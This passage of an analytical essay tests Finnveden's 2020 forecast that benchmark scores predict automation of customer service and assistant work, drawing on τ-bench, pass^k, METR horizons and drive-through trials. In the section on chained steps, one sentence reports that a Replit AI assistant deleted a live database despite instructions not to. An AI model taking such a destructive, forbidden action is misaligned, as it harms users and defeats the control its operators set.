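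In each row, both versions would take a person following the rules roughly the same amount of work. Somebody who saw GPT-4's accuracy at reversing likely sentences and expected the same accuracy on unlikely ones would have overestimated it by 44 points. Public examples of a task tend to be the common ones, so a forecaster who extrapolates from them to a company's unusual cases will usually be too optimistic.

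### What newer models have changed

Some of these gaps have closed. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave many of the same tasks to o1-preview. Earlier models had done much worse on rare versions of a task than on common ones, but o1-preview scored about the same on both. It got 100% right when forming acronyms from the first letters of a list of words, and 99.9% when using the second letters, which is a much rarer task.

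The gap returned when the tasks became harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also still did better when the answer was more likely, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's result on likely sentences, but its accuracy still depended on something a user would not expect to make the task harder.

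A later experiment found a similar weakness in GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) tested it on predicting the results of short programs that compare two numbers. When the programs used an unfamiliar notation, GPT-5 needed more text to work out its answers and was less accurate. It remained less accurate even when allowed to write more.

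Models that reason at length also fail some questions that look trivial. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a study from Google DeepMind, changed well-known puzzles so that the solution became obvious. A river-crossing puzzle, for instance, becomes trivial if the boat has room for everyone. The models excelled at the original puzzles but tended to fail the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they had memorized the originals.

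*BrainBench* (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions meant to be trivially easy for people. All eight models got three of the questions wrong every time and ten others right every time. Some types of trap appeared in both groups, so knowing the type was not enough to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The study did not test people, so the questions may be harder for them than intended.

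Collections like these have their own selection problem, because researchers look for questions that models will get wrong. In the worked example, the tasks a model solves have an average difficulty of 2.33, and those it fails average 4. A reader who extrapolates from published failures will therefore be too pessimistic, just as one who extrapolates from solved benchmarks will be too optimistic. The failures show that a task can look easy but be hard for a model, but they don't show that this happens often in ordinary work. "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier", a 2023 field experiment with knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, gave this unevenness in what models can do a popular name.

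### Whether the two kinds of difficulty are converging

Recent findings are mixed on whether the mismatch shrinks as models improve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2022 that it might diminish over time, according to a press release from Universitat Politècnica de València.

Tasks that are hard for people also tend to be hard for some models. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), people and small language models tried to understand computer code deliberately made confusing. For models trained to reason, success on each task had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.47 with people's success. For the other models, the correlation was close to zero. Even 0.47 is modest, since in a linear relationship human results would account for about 22% (0.47 squared) of the variation in the model's results.

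*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also found that 142 people and 46 models showed similar patterns of error on questions about causes. But the leading models, which got up to 90% right and outperformed the people, matched the human pattern less closely than other models did. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, likewise concludes that a problem's difficulty for models matches its difficulty for people less closely as models become more capable. The models wrote longer chains of reasoning for problems that people find hard, but the length was a poor predictor of which problems the models would get wrong.

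*KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models' results with students' nationwide error rates on ten years of South Korean university entrance mathematics. It reports that extra reasoning changes both how many problems a model solves and which ones, and that some models overthink the easier problems. A forecaster can't assume that a model given more time to reason will fix its mistakes on the easiest-looking problems first.

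This divergence is partly harmless, because a model that solves nearly everything has few failures left, and those may come from odd wording or errors in the answer key, which have little to do with difficulty for people. A low correlation matters less when failures are rare, but it still makes apparent difficulty less useful for predicting them.

The errors of judgement may also cluster by type of task. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles with spelling constraints. People easily found words such as "data" and "papa", but the models missed them over 92% of the time, although they clearly knew the words. Models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people. (The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of agreement used different units.)

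Finnveden's errors cancel out only if a forecast averages over many types of task. Suppose people overestimate models on spelling puzzles and underestimate them on translation. Their judgements may be unbiased across all language tasks, but a company that wants to automate crossword editing will always get forecasts that are too optimistic.

### Item response theory

Psychologists who design exams commonly estimate difficulty with item response theory rather than relying on how hard a question looks. The method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from a table of who got what right. In its simplest form, the chance that someone of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). The chance is 50% if ability equals difficulty and 88% if ability is two units higher. Epoch AI's capability index applies much the same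 idea to whole benchmarks.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) uses the method on 12 models and a set of questions with a hidden trap. In the title question, the obvious answer overlooks that the car has to be at the car wash too. The paper compares each question's estimated difficulty with a rating of how natural its wording is. The correlation was −0.059, so naturally worded questions were no easier or harder for the models than others. Naturalness is only one part of how a question looks, but it might influence a forecaster.

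Item response theory has two drawbacks for forecasting. It cannot estimate a new question's difficulty until several models have tried the question, and by then the forecaster could look at the results directly. The estimates also depend on which models were tested. In the car wash study, the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped least with those of the other models, so difficulties estimated mainly from weaker models might predict its failures poorly.

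### Rating the demands of a task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that can estimate a question's difficulty before any model has tried it. The method rates how much of each of several abilities the question requires, rather than how hard it looks overall. The list of abilities builds on the one Tolan and colleagues used to connect benchmarks with occupations.

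There are 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. Each level of each scale has a written description and three example questions. A separate measure records how hard it is to get the answer by guessing.

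The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o rates every question on every scale. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which gave 289,944 ratings.
2. A model answers all the questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot the model's success rate against the level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. They fit an S-shaped curve, and the level at which the model succeeds half the time is its ability on that scale.
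4. A separate program learns from the ratings and results to estimate the model's chance of success on any rated question.

Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. A scheduling assistant that reads well but can't tell what the sender wants has almost the same problem. A single rating of overall difficulty would hide such a weakness.

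This approach also avoids the selection effect in the worked example, because the ratings do not depend on whether a model solved the question, and the curves use the model's failures as well as its successes.

The ratings are fairly consistent. Five people who applied the scales had an average agreement of 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the ratings the five people settled on after discussion.

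Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1. Their main measure is how often the method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They compared the method with two programs that predict success from the text of a question. One represents the text by averaging numerical codes for its words, and the other is a fine-tuned Llama model.

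| Basis of the prediction | Questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Average word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The column for new benchmarks is the closest to Finnveden's problem, because the program had no results from the benchmark it was predicting. On these benchmarks, the program based on average word codes was no better than guessing and the fine-tuned Llama fell to 0.69, but the program using demand ratings still ordered the two questions correctly three times out of four. This is good evidence that a structured judgement of difficulty can carry over to unfamiliar tests.

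The program is less useful for single decisions, because it gets one comparison in four wrong and would often send the wrong email to the assistant. Its estimates are better for large batches. On new benchmarks, its predicted chances of success differed from the real success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. A manager could use it to estimate how many of a thousand emails a model would handle correctly, but not to identify which ones the model would get wrong.

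The predictions were also less accurate for stronger models, which matter most for forecasting. On new benchmarks, the predictions scored 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, because a program can't learn where a strong model fails if the model rarely fails. They expect harder and more varied questions to help, but had not yet shown this.

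Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version that later appeared in *Nature*, gives a more favorable figure of about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o's score is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, but these scores measure the ordering of pairs, so they are not interchangeable with the accuracy figure.

A follow-up, *Scales++* (2025), uses the same kind of ratings to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark. Testing then takes fewer resources, but the paper does not test whether the ratings can predict performance at work.

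For office tasks, the main limitation is that all the questions came from existing benchmarks. Only about 300 of the 16,108 could be used to measure how well a model understands other people's minds, which is much of what an assistant needs to interpret Ruth's email. Few involved taking actions and responding to the results. The scales also apply only to questions that somebody has already written down, so "find out whether Amir has a deadline" gets no rating unless somebody has listed it as part of the job.

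## Breaking a job into questions, and how reliable each answer must be

Finnveden's fourth premise is that many jobs break into subtasks no harder than the benchmark questions. If a forecaster's list of these subtasks leaves out part of the work, a model could do everything on the list and still fail at the job. Even a complete list may be so long that an error rate too low to matter on a benchmark would ruin most attempts at the whole job.

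### A customer service worker and a journalist

The researcher who disputed the argument pointed out that customer service workers have to operate complicated company software. To automate the job, a company would have to turn everything a worker might do, including dealings with colleagues, into one API (a set of commands that other programs can use). It would also have to write its policies, such as what a worker may disclose, into the software.

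The model has to write and run a small program at almost every turn of the conversation. If a customer asks for "the other one instead", the program has to refer to something from several turns ago. If the request could mean two things, the model should ask which one the customer means before running anything. SuperGLUE's questions come one at a time, so they do not test either skill.

The researcher also doubted that a company with such an API would still want the model. Once the commands are clear enough for a model, a web page can offer them directly to customers, as many companies already do for tracking and canceling orders. But a web page helps only customers who know which action they need, and some customers call because they don't know which one that is.

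The researcher's other example was journalism. Reporters have to decide what is newsworthy, whom to approach, what to ask and which sources to trust on which points. They also have to reach an understanding with their sources about how the article will represent them. People had cited GPT-3's ability to write convincing news articles as a sign of its power, but writing such articles is different from doing this work. Without it, a reporter is only paraphrasing what others have printed, and websites were already doing that by republishing agency reports.

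In both jobs, much of the skill is in deciding which question to ask next. Finnveden accepted this point about journalism, so support for his premise has to come from narrower jobs such as routine scheduling.

### Accountability and software

The researcher argued that responsibility, as well as accuracy, may hold automation back. People in many jobs, most clearly judges, help to make the rules, give reasons for their decisions and answer for the results. Automation shifts all of that responsibility to whoever builds and runs the system, and they may demand more reliability from it than they would from an employee.

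Finnveden replied that societies have spent a couple of centuries automating work with machines that nobody can hold accountable. He thought machine learning was different mainly because it is harder to interpret, so the standard might be somewhat higher, but not drastically. A tribunal in British Columbia has since confirmed that companies remain liable for what their chatbots tell people, according to a 2024 article cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The ruling supports the researcher on who bears the responsibility, but it does not show that companies need a higher standard for chatbots, since they are often liable for what their employees say too.

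The researcher argued that software components rely on each other working exactly as intended, so one wrong output can cause disproportionate damage further along. The example was Tesla's work on self-driving cars. Finnveden agreed that accuracy above 99.99% is very hard to reach and that cars need it, but he thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% was fine for cheap purchases, personal assistance and help with research. He estimated that someone who orders every day would get about one wrong order a year, though those rates actually give between one in nearly three years and almost four a year. Users could check important emails themselves before sending them.

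Finnveden also argued that operating software should be easier than understanding language. A model that can use the interfaces made for people does not need a special API, so operating software should be no harder than using those interfaces. He pointed to Google Duplex, which books tables by calling restaurants, though he conceded that people can be more forgiving than software. The researcher answered that the hard part is connecting the conversation to the commands so that the conversation ends with the result the business wants.

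They also disagreed about cases that nobody has written down. The researcher thought that automating a task with ordinary software basically requires being able to say exactly what one wants. Finnveden replied that machine learning requires only enough examples and people who can recognize a good result. This works well for photographs of birds, which anyone can judge at a glance, but it may take days to find out whether an office assistant was right to offer Ruth a meeting next week.

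### Where a simulated shop assistant goes wrong

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested language models on customer service directly. They worked at Sierra, a company that builds such systems. Each task runs as follows:

1. A language model plays a customer with hidden instructions, such as to return a water bottle and ask about exchanging an office chair.
2. The agent (the model under test, with access to software) gets the company's written policy and commands for reading and changing its database.
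3. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.
4. A program checks that the database matches the one correct outcome and that the agent gave the customer any information the task requires.

GPT-4o, the best model in June 2024, solved 61% of the 115 tasks in an online shop and 35% of the 50 tasks at an airline.

Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In 55% of them, the agent put a wrong detail into a command or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25%, it chose the wrong kind of action. For example, the shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to list all the items first. One customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items", but the agent exchanged one and then couldn't exchange the other. In 19%, the agent did only part of what the customer wanted. One customer needed a wrong address corrected in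 all of her orders, but the agent stopped after checking a single order.

These failures give each side some support. When GPT-4o got a detail wrong, it had usually picked the right type of command, so Finnveden was right that issuing commands is not the main obstacle. But the exchange and the addresses fit the researcher's account. The agent failed because it didn't ask whether the customer had other orders, which is an easier question than any in SuperGLUE.

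Written rules also matter more in some jobs than in others. Without the written policy, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61% to 57% in the shop, where common sense is usually enough. At the airline, where baggage allowances depend on cabin class and membership level, the score fell from 33% to 11%. Success on a common-sense benchmark is therefore a better guide to the shop job than to the airline job.

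τ-bench leaves out cases that the rules do not settle, because Yao and colleagues rewrote each task until only one outcome was correct. A high score would not show that an agent can handle a request nobody foresaw.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose rescheduling a meeting takes n steps, all of which have to be right, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent, the chance of completing the job is pⁿ.

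| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

A model with 90% accuracy, roughly the human average on SuperGLUE, would correctly complete only one in eight 20-step jobs. To get 98% of these jobs right, it would need 99.9% accuracy per step, which SuperGLUE's smaller tests cannot measure. A model that gets 2% of all possible WSC questions wrong could still get a perfect score on the test by luck, but the same error rate per step would cause a third of 20-step jobs to fail.

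The calculation is too pessimistic if the model can recover from errors. If it makes an error on 5% of steps but fixes four out of five of those errors, its effective accuracy is 99%, and its chance of getting all 20 steps right rises from 36% to 82%. Recovery depends partly on the software. In τ-bench, a command with an unknown payment method returns an error message, so the agent can try again. But the agent gets no error message if it charges for the wrong number of bags, because the software does not check that rule. Some actions also can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

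A model can also hand a case to a person. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden listed useful skills that the benchmarks test, including the ability to recognize when information is missing and a human has to step in.

Errors are rarely independent, and this can raise or lower the share of jobs completed correctly. Suppose a model misunderstands 5% of requests, gets every step of those wrong, and makes no other errors. Its accuracy per step is still 95%, but it completes 95% of 20-step jobs correctly, instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent. If every 20-step job instead contains exactly one error, accuracy per step is again 95%, but no job is completed correctly. When errors cluster in a few requests, fewer jobs fail than the table suggests, but having a second model check the first is also less useful, because both may misunderstand the same requests.

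Finally, many mistakes do little harm. If only two of the 20 steps matter, such as the date and the guest list, a model with 95% accuracy gets both right about 90% of the time. An employer can also compare the savings with the cost of failures. If the assistant saves Amir's company $4 on every request, including the 18% it gets wrong, it is worth using as long as an average failure costs less than about $22. A meeting in the wrong week may well cost less than that, but a refund to the wrong customer could cancel the savings from hundreds of requests.

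### Finnveden's guess that 90% means 99%

Finnveden guesses that 90% on most of these benchmarks means at least 99% in ordinary interactions. This matters to an employer because raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the share of 20-step jobs completed from 12% to 82%.

Finnveden and the researcher were partly talking about different things. When the researcher denied the guess, Finnveden explained that he thought these benchmarks looked hard compared with ordinary conversation, not that all benchmarks were hard. The researcher answered that holding an ordinary conversation is much harder than SuperGLUE. But Finnveden had meant the narrower task of answering set questions about sentences sampled from conversations.

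On the narrower claim, BERT's scores give him some support, since it did far better on pronouns from Wikipedia than on Winograd sentences. A proper test would need new data:

1. Choose a model that scores about 90% on several of the benchmarks after seeing only a few examples of each.
2. Draw 1,000 messages at random from a company's email, and keep the unclear ones.
3. Write the same kinds of questions about them as in the benchmarks, such as what a pronoun refers to or whether the sender has agreed.
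4. Have people who know the background answer the questions and mark those with no single answer.
5. Count the model's errors, and separately count how many of the requests it would have handled correctly from start to finish.

On 1,000 messages with one question each, a model with 99% accuracy would make about 10 errors and one with 96.5% accuracy would make about 35, a large enough difference to tell them apart. This comparison requires that far fewer than 1% of the official answers be wrong, which is hard to achieve. Rabanser and colleagues report that another team found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks.

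Finnveden could be right about single questions and the researcher right about whole requests, because the count for whole requests includes questions that nobody thought to write. τ-bench can't settle this, since its designers wrote the tasks themselves instead of sampling real requests.

### Pass^k

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure how consistently an agent succeeds on the same task, which an average success rate does not show. It is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can run several versions and keep the one that works, but an agent serving a customer gets only one attempt.

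If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four successes in five attempts, both attempts succeeded in 6 of the 10 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^4, the chance of solving a task in all four of four attempts. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^4 of 50%, while one with an even chance on every task has a pass^4 of about 6%. An employer could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but the second isn't reliable on any task.

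GPT-4o was in between. If its 61% success rate in the shop had applied equally to every task, it would have solved only 2% of them eight times in a row. The actual share was just under 25%, so it could do some of the tasks fairly dependably.

The leading models of 2026 still have this problem. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step tasks in realistic software products, with no partial credit. The best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of single attempts. It solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8% all three times, so its results were inconsistent on about 29% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 had a similar gap, solving 83.0% at least once and 57.6% all three times. An agent could easily succeed at one of these inconsistent tasks in a company's trial and then fail at it with a customer.

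### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Estimates by METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, illustrate how much shorter tasks must be for a model to meet a stricter success rate. METR measures the length of each task by how long it takes skilled people, then fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The tasks are mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

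In November 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at 32 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% made the horizon about 5 times shorter for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 11 times shorter for Claude Opus 4.5, which reversed their order. The estimates are very uncertain, so the reversal may be due to chance. Both models are also older than the leading ones of 2026.

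If a model were equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, because 0.5 to the power of 0.32 is 0.8. The measured gaps between the two horizons are much larger. The success rate therefore falls more slowly with task length than it would if the work were a chain of independent steps. These models fail some short tasks while completing some very long ones, so a manager can't make them reliable just by giving them shorter jobs.

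### How far newer models have narrowed the gap

On some customer service tests, the gap has almost disappeared. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the customer has to take actions too, as in a call to technical support. GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the shop tasks but only 34% of the new phone company tasks. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, now lists a top score of 99.1% on the phone company tasks, so that test is solved.

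Sierra then made the job more like real office work. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank with 698 internal documents. An average task requires information from about 19 of them and between 9 and 10 commands. The agent starts with 14 commands and has to discover up to 51 others by reading the documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the bank's rules and the card's history mean that the agent has to cancel it, so an agent that freezes the card will fail even if it understood the request perfectly.

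In March 2026, the best score on the 97 banking tasks was 25.5%, and no model solved more than 13.4% of them four times in a row. Even when Shi and colleagues supplied the right documents, the best model reached only 39.7%, so searching was not the only difficulty. After the release of Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra reported that about 63 points of improvement remained, which implies a best score near 37%. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* is 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, with two other models within a point of it. The best score has roughly doubled since March, though the test conditions may differ somewhat.

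The arithmetic of chained steps shows how small an improvement this may require. If a banking task consisted of 9.5 independent commands, success on 25.5% of tasks would correspond to about 87% accuracy per command, and 51.3% to about 93%. Completing nine tasks in ten would take about 99%. (This is only a rough guide, since tasks differ in length and errors are not independent.)

The way customers contact the company also matters. *τ-Voice* reports that, on tasks based on τ²-Bench, GPT-5 solved 85% in writing, while voice agents solved 31% to 51% in live conversations, even with clear audio. A forecast for a call center based on written questions would have been far too optimistic.

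Consistency has improved less than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on GAIA, a test of general assistance, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. They combined measures of whether results repeat, whether performance survives small changes, and whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results into one score. Over 24 months, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents performed well with broken tools, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction.

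One of these measures gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five identical results score 1, even if all five are failures, and a four-to-one split scores 0.36. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists two agents with similar accuracy, 83.1% and 80.8%, whose average scores on this measure are 0.77 and 0.65. An employer would still benefit from the higher accuracy of newer models, even where their consistency has hardly changed.

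Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work. In most of Finnveden's examples of tolerable errors, somebody does check, such as a user who reads important emails before they go out. A solved benchmark is much better evidence that a system can give this kind of help than that it can issue refunds on its own.

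## What happened to the jobs named in the 2020 forecast

Finnveden's four premises support only the claim that developers could adapt a model with near-perfect benchmark scores to customer service, personal assistant work and research assistant work. To forecast when these jobs might be automated, he also had to estimate when scores would get that high. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check his predictions about scores and, less conclusively, those about jobs.

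### How Finnveden extended the trend

Brown and colleagues had trained eight models of increasing size, of which GPT-3 was the largest, and tested them on the same benchmarks. Finnveden did not simply plot scores against size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which was far more text than the small ones needed. This made the small models look too good compared with GPT-3. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, he used the models' loss instead, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. His method had four steps:

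1. Rescale every score so that 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible score. Where a human score was available, he assumed that the best possible score was about five points higher.
2. Group the benchmarks into eleven categories, such as translation, SuperGLUE and the Winograd tests, and give each category equal weight in the overall average.
3. Plot the rescaled scores against the logarithm of the loss, and fit both a straight line and an S-shaped curve.
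4. Use scaling laws, which are formulas relating loss to a model's size and the amount of text it trains on, to work out how much computation would bring the loss down to a given level. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations for N parameters and D tokens.

On WinoGrande, for example, people score 94.0, so the assumed maximum is 99. GPT-3's score of 77.7 is 27.7 points above chance out of a possible 49, or 0.57 on the new scale.

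Most categories had improved at similar, steady rates. Scores on arithmetic and word unscrambling had stayed near zero and then risen quickly, while scores on ANLI had barely started to rise. An S-shaped curve is hard to fit before the data have passed its steepest point, so Finnveden assumed this point was at 0.5. He suspected the straight lines were too optimistic above 0.9 and the S-shaped curves were, if anything, too pessimistic.

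According to the 2020 forecast, near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's training computation, which would cost about $1 billion. They were more likely than not at 100,000 to 1 million times, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better software might reduce this to a tenth, and cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years might bring it down further, to between $1 billion and $10 billion. The forecast therefore implies that a suitable model could become affordable between about 2025 and 2030.

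Finnveden thought such a model would be "more than sufficient" for the jobs he had named, although introducing it could still take years. He called his estimate a very shaky upper bound, because companies might find a cheaper way to automate the same work.

### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden checked his curves against results from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D formula, its training took about eight times as much computation as GPT-3's. PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE, matched it on common sense and reading, and was below it on the Winograd tests, question answering and sentence completion. Its average was almost exactly as predicted.

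Finnveden did not give the average much weight, because counting all categories equally was an arbitrary choice. He also pointed out that PaLM came two years after GPT-3 and should have benefited from better training methods, which would make a score on the old trend slightly disappointing. The scaling laws had also changed. DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model showed that developers could get better results from the same computation by training smaller models on more text. Under the new laws, Finnveden's curves implied faster progress.

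In May 2023 he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. PaLM-2 was again close to the trend, though its size and training data were known only from a press leak. For GPT-4 he used Epoch AI's estimate of its training computation, which is about 60 times GPT-3's. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of his more than 20 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
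| ARC | Grade-school science | Better |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in a short scene | As expected |
| WinoGrande | Pronouns | Worse |
| DROP | Reading combined with arithmetic | Worse |

GPT-4's average was again on the trend, but Finnveden would have expected it to be higher because of better algorithms and fine-tuning. On WinoGrande, GPT-4's score of 87.5 is 0.77 on his scale, so a 60-fold increase in computation had closed a little less than half the gap between GPT-3 and the maximum. In the comments, he estimated that reaching an average of 0.9 would take about ten times more computation, and 0.95 about a thousand times more.

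These checks support the method for predicting average scores one or two orders of magnitude ahead, but they do not test the forecast of five or six orders of magnitude. The misses on individual tests also matter, because a job may depend heavily on one ability. Finnveden himself wrote in 2022 that newer, harder tests would be more informative than almost solved benchmarks.

### When the benchmarks were solved

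Fine-tuned models solved SuperGLUE in January 2021, when DeBERTa passed the human average. The date for general models is much less clear. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was still 6.5 points below people on WinoGrande. Its four published results are not enough to determine whether it met Finnveden's few-shot standard, and training on similar tasks may have inflated later models' scores. March 2023 is therefore best treated as the earliest date when a general model came close.

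The forecasting website Metaculus used a similar test in a 2020 question about when the first "weakly general AI" would appear. One of the question's four criteria is a score of at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, such as WinoGrande. The same system must also pass a type of Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT college entrance exam, and learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

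The question needs its other criteria because a specialist system can meet the Winograd criterion. Unicorn, a fine-tuned model, passed 90% on WinoGrande in 2021, while GPT-4, a far more general model, fell 2.5 points short of that threshold in 2023.

### Taking orders at a drive-through

Finnveden's example of automated customer service was drive-through ordering, which McDonald's was already trying. McDonald's had bought Apprente, a voice software startup, in 2019. In 2021 it reported that the system was 85% accurate at ten Chicago restaurants and that staff had to step in on about one order in five.

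IBM then took over development. According to The Washington Times (2024), McDonald's had used the system in more than 100 restaurants since 2021 before it told franchise owners that it would shut the system off by July 26, 2024. Customers had complained about its mistakes for years. Techlicious' *McDonald's quietly tests AI drive-thru ordering at 5 Chicago locations* (2026) describes a video in which the system keeps adding chicken nuggets to an order while the customer tells it to stop.

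The McDonald's trial ended three and a half years after DeBERTa passed the human average on SuperGLUE, and 16 months after GPT-4's release. It is still a poor test of Finnveden's claim, which was about adapting a general model with near-perfect scores, because the McDonald's system was developed from software older than GPT-3. Its failure shows that one system's high score is weak evidence of how well a different system will work in restaurants.

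Newer systems provide a better test. Intouch Insight, a company that sends mystery shoppers to restaurants, has surveyed them in two successive years. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion shows the drive-thru has entered a new phase* gives the 2025 intervention rate, and Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) gives the other figures from the two surveys.

| Measurement | AI orders on which staff stepped in | Orders correct |
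|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, ten restaurants, 2021 | 20% | 85% |
| Bojangles, Taco Bell and Wendy's, 2025 | 22% | 82.5% |
| Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, 2026 | 16% | 90.8% |

The 2026 shoppers made 120 visits to restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. The software took at least part of the order on 92 visits and finished 77 of those orders. The change since 2025 in how often staff stepped in is probably larger than the table suggests, because the earlier survey included Bojangles, where they did so on only 3% of orders. If each chain received a third of the visits, staff stepped in on about 31% of orders at the other two. But with samples this small, chance could account for several percentage points of any difference.

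A 10% error rate is close to that of restaurants where people take the orders. In Intouch's main survey of 13 chains, 89.3% of orders were correct. Many mistakes happen after the order is taken, such as when the kitchen leaves out a condiment, so the measure doesn't isolate how well the software understood customers. The comparison does support Finnveden's view that ordinary work often tolerates far more error than a self-driving car does. Average times were also almost identical, at 5 minutes 14 seconds with AI and 5 minutes 15 seconds at the same chains in the main survey.

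Nearly three in ten shoppers still had to repeat something to the software, and about a fifth found the exchange difficult. One wanted chili instead of fries with a combo meal and ended up paying for both. A person would rarely find this request hard, and it is no more ambiguous than a Winograd sentence.

PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites a less favorable *QSR Magazine* report on the same three chains, in which AI completed only 40% of orders without help from staff, double the previous year's rate. The comparable figure from Intouch would be 84%. The gap is too large to be chance, so the two probably define help differently. Both counts nevertheless suggest improvement. At Checkers & Rally's, which took more than 11 million orders by AI in 2026, the share needing staff fell by half between January and December.

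McDonald's has also returned to automated drive-thru ordering, this time with Google. Techlicious reports that the new system was running in five restaurants in June 2026, and that a franchise owner claimed it completed about 90% of orders without staff, a figure McDonald's had not confirmed. According to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru*, the company plans to start rolling out the system across the United States in 2027. McDonald's says the system is more than 90% accurate and expects it to save at least 50 hours of labor per restaurant each week, but nobody has audited either number.

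### What held order taking back

Some of the delays are evidence that models couldn't do the work. The early McDonald's system misunderstood people, and newer ones still need help with a noticeable share of orders. But some of the difficulty is in hearing what people say, which SuperGLUE never tested. In October 2026, the best scores on the leaderboards of Scale Labs, Scale AI's testing arm, were 82.0 on a test of long written conversations and 60.4 on a test of spoken ones. The two tests use different questions, so the comparison is rough, but *τ-Voice* also found a drop when customer service tasks moved from writing to speech.

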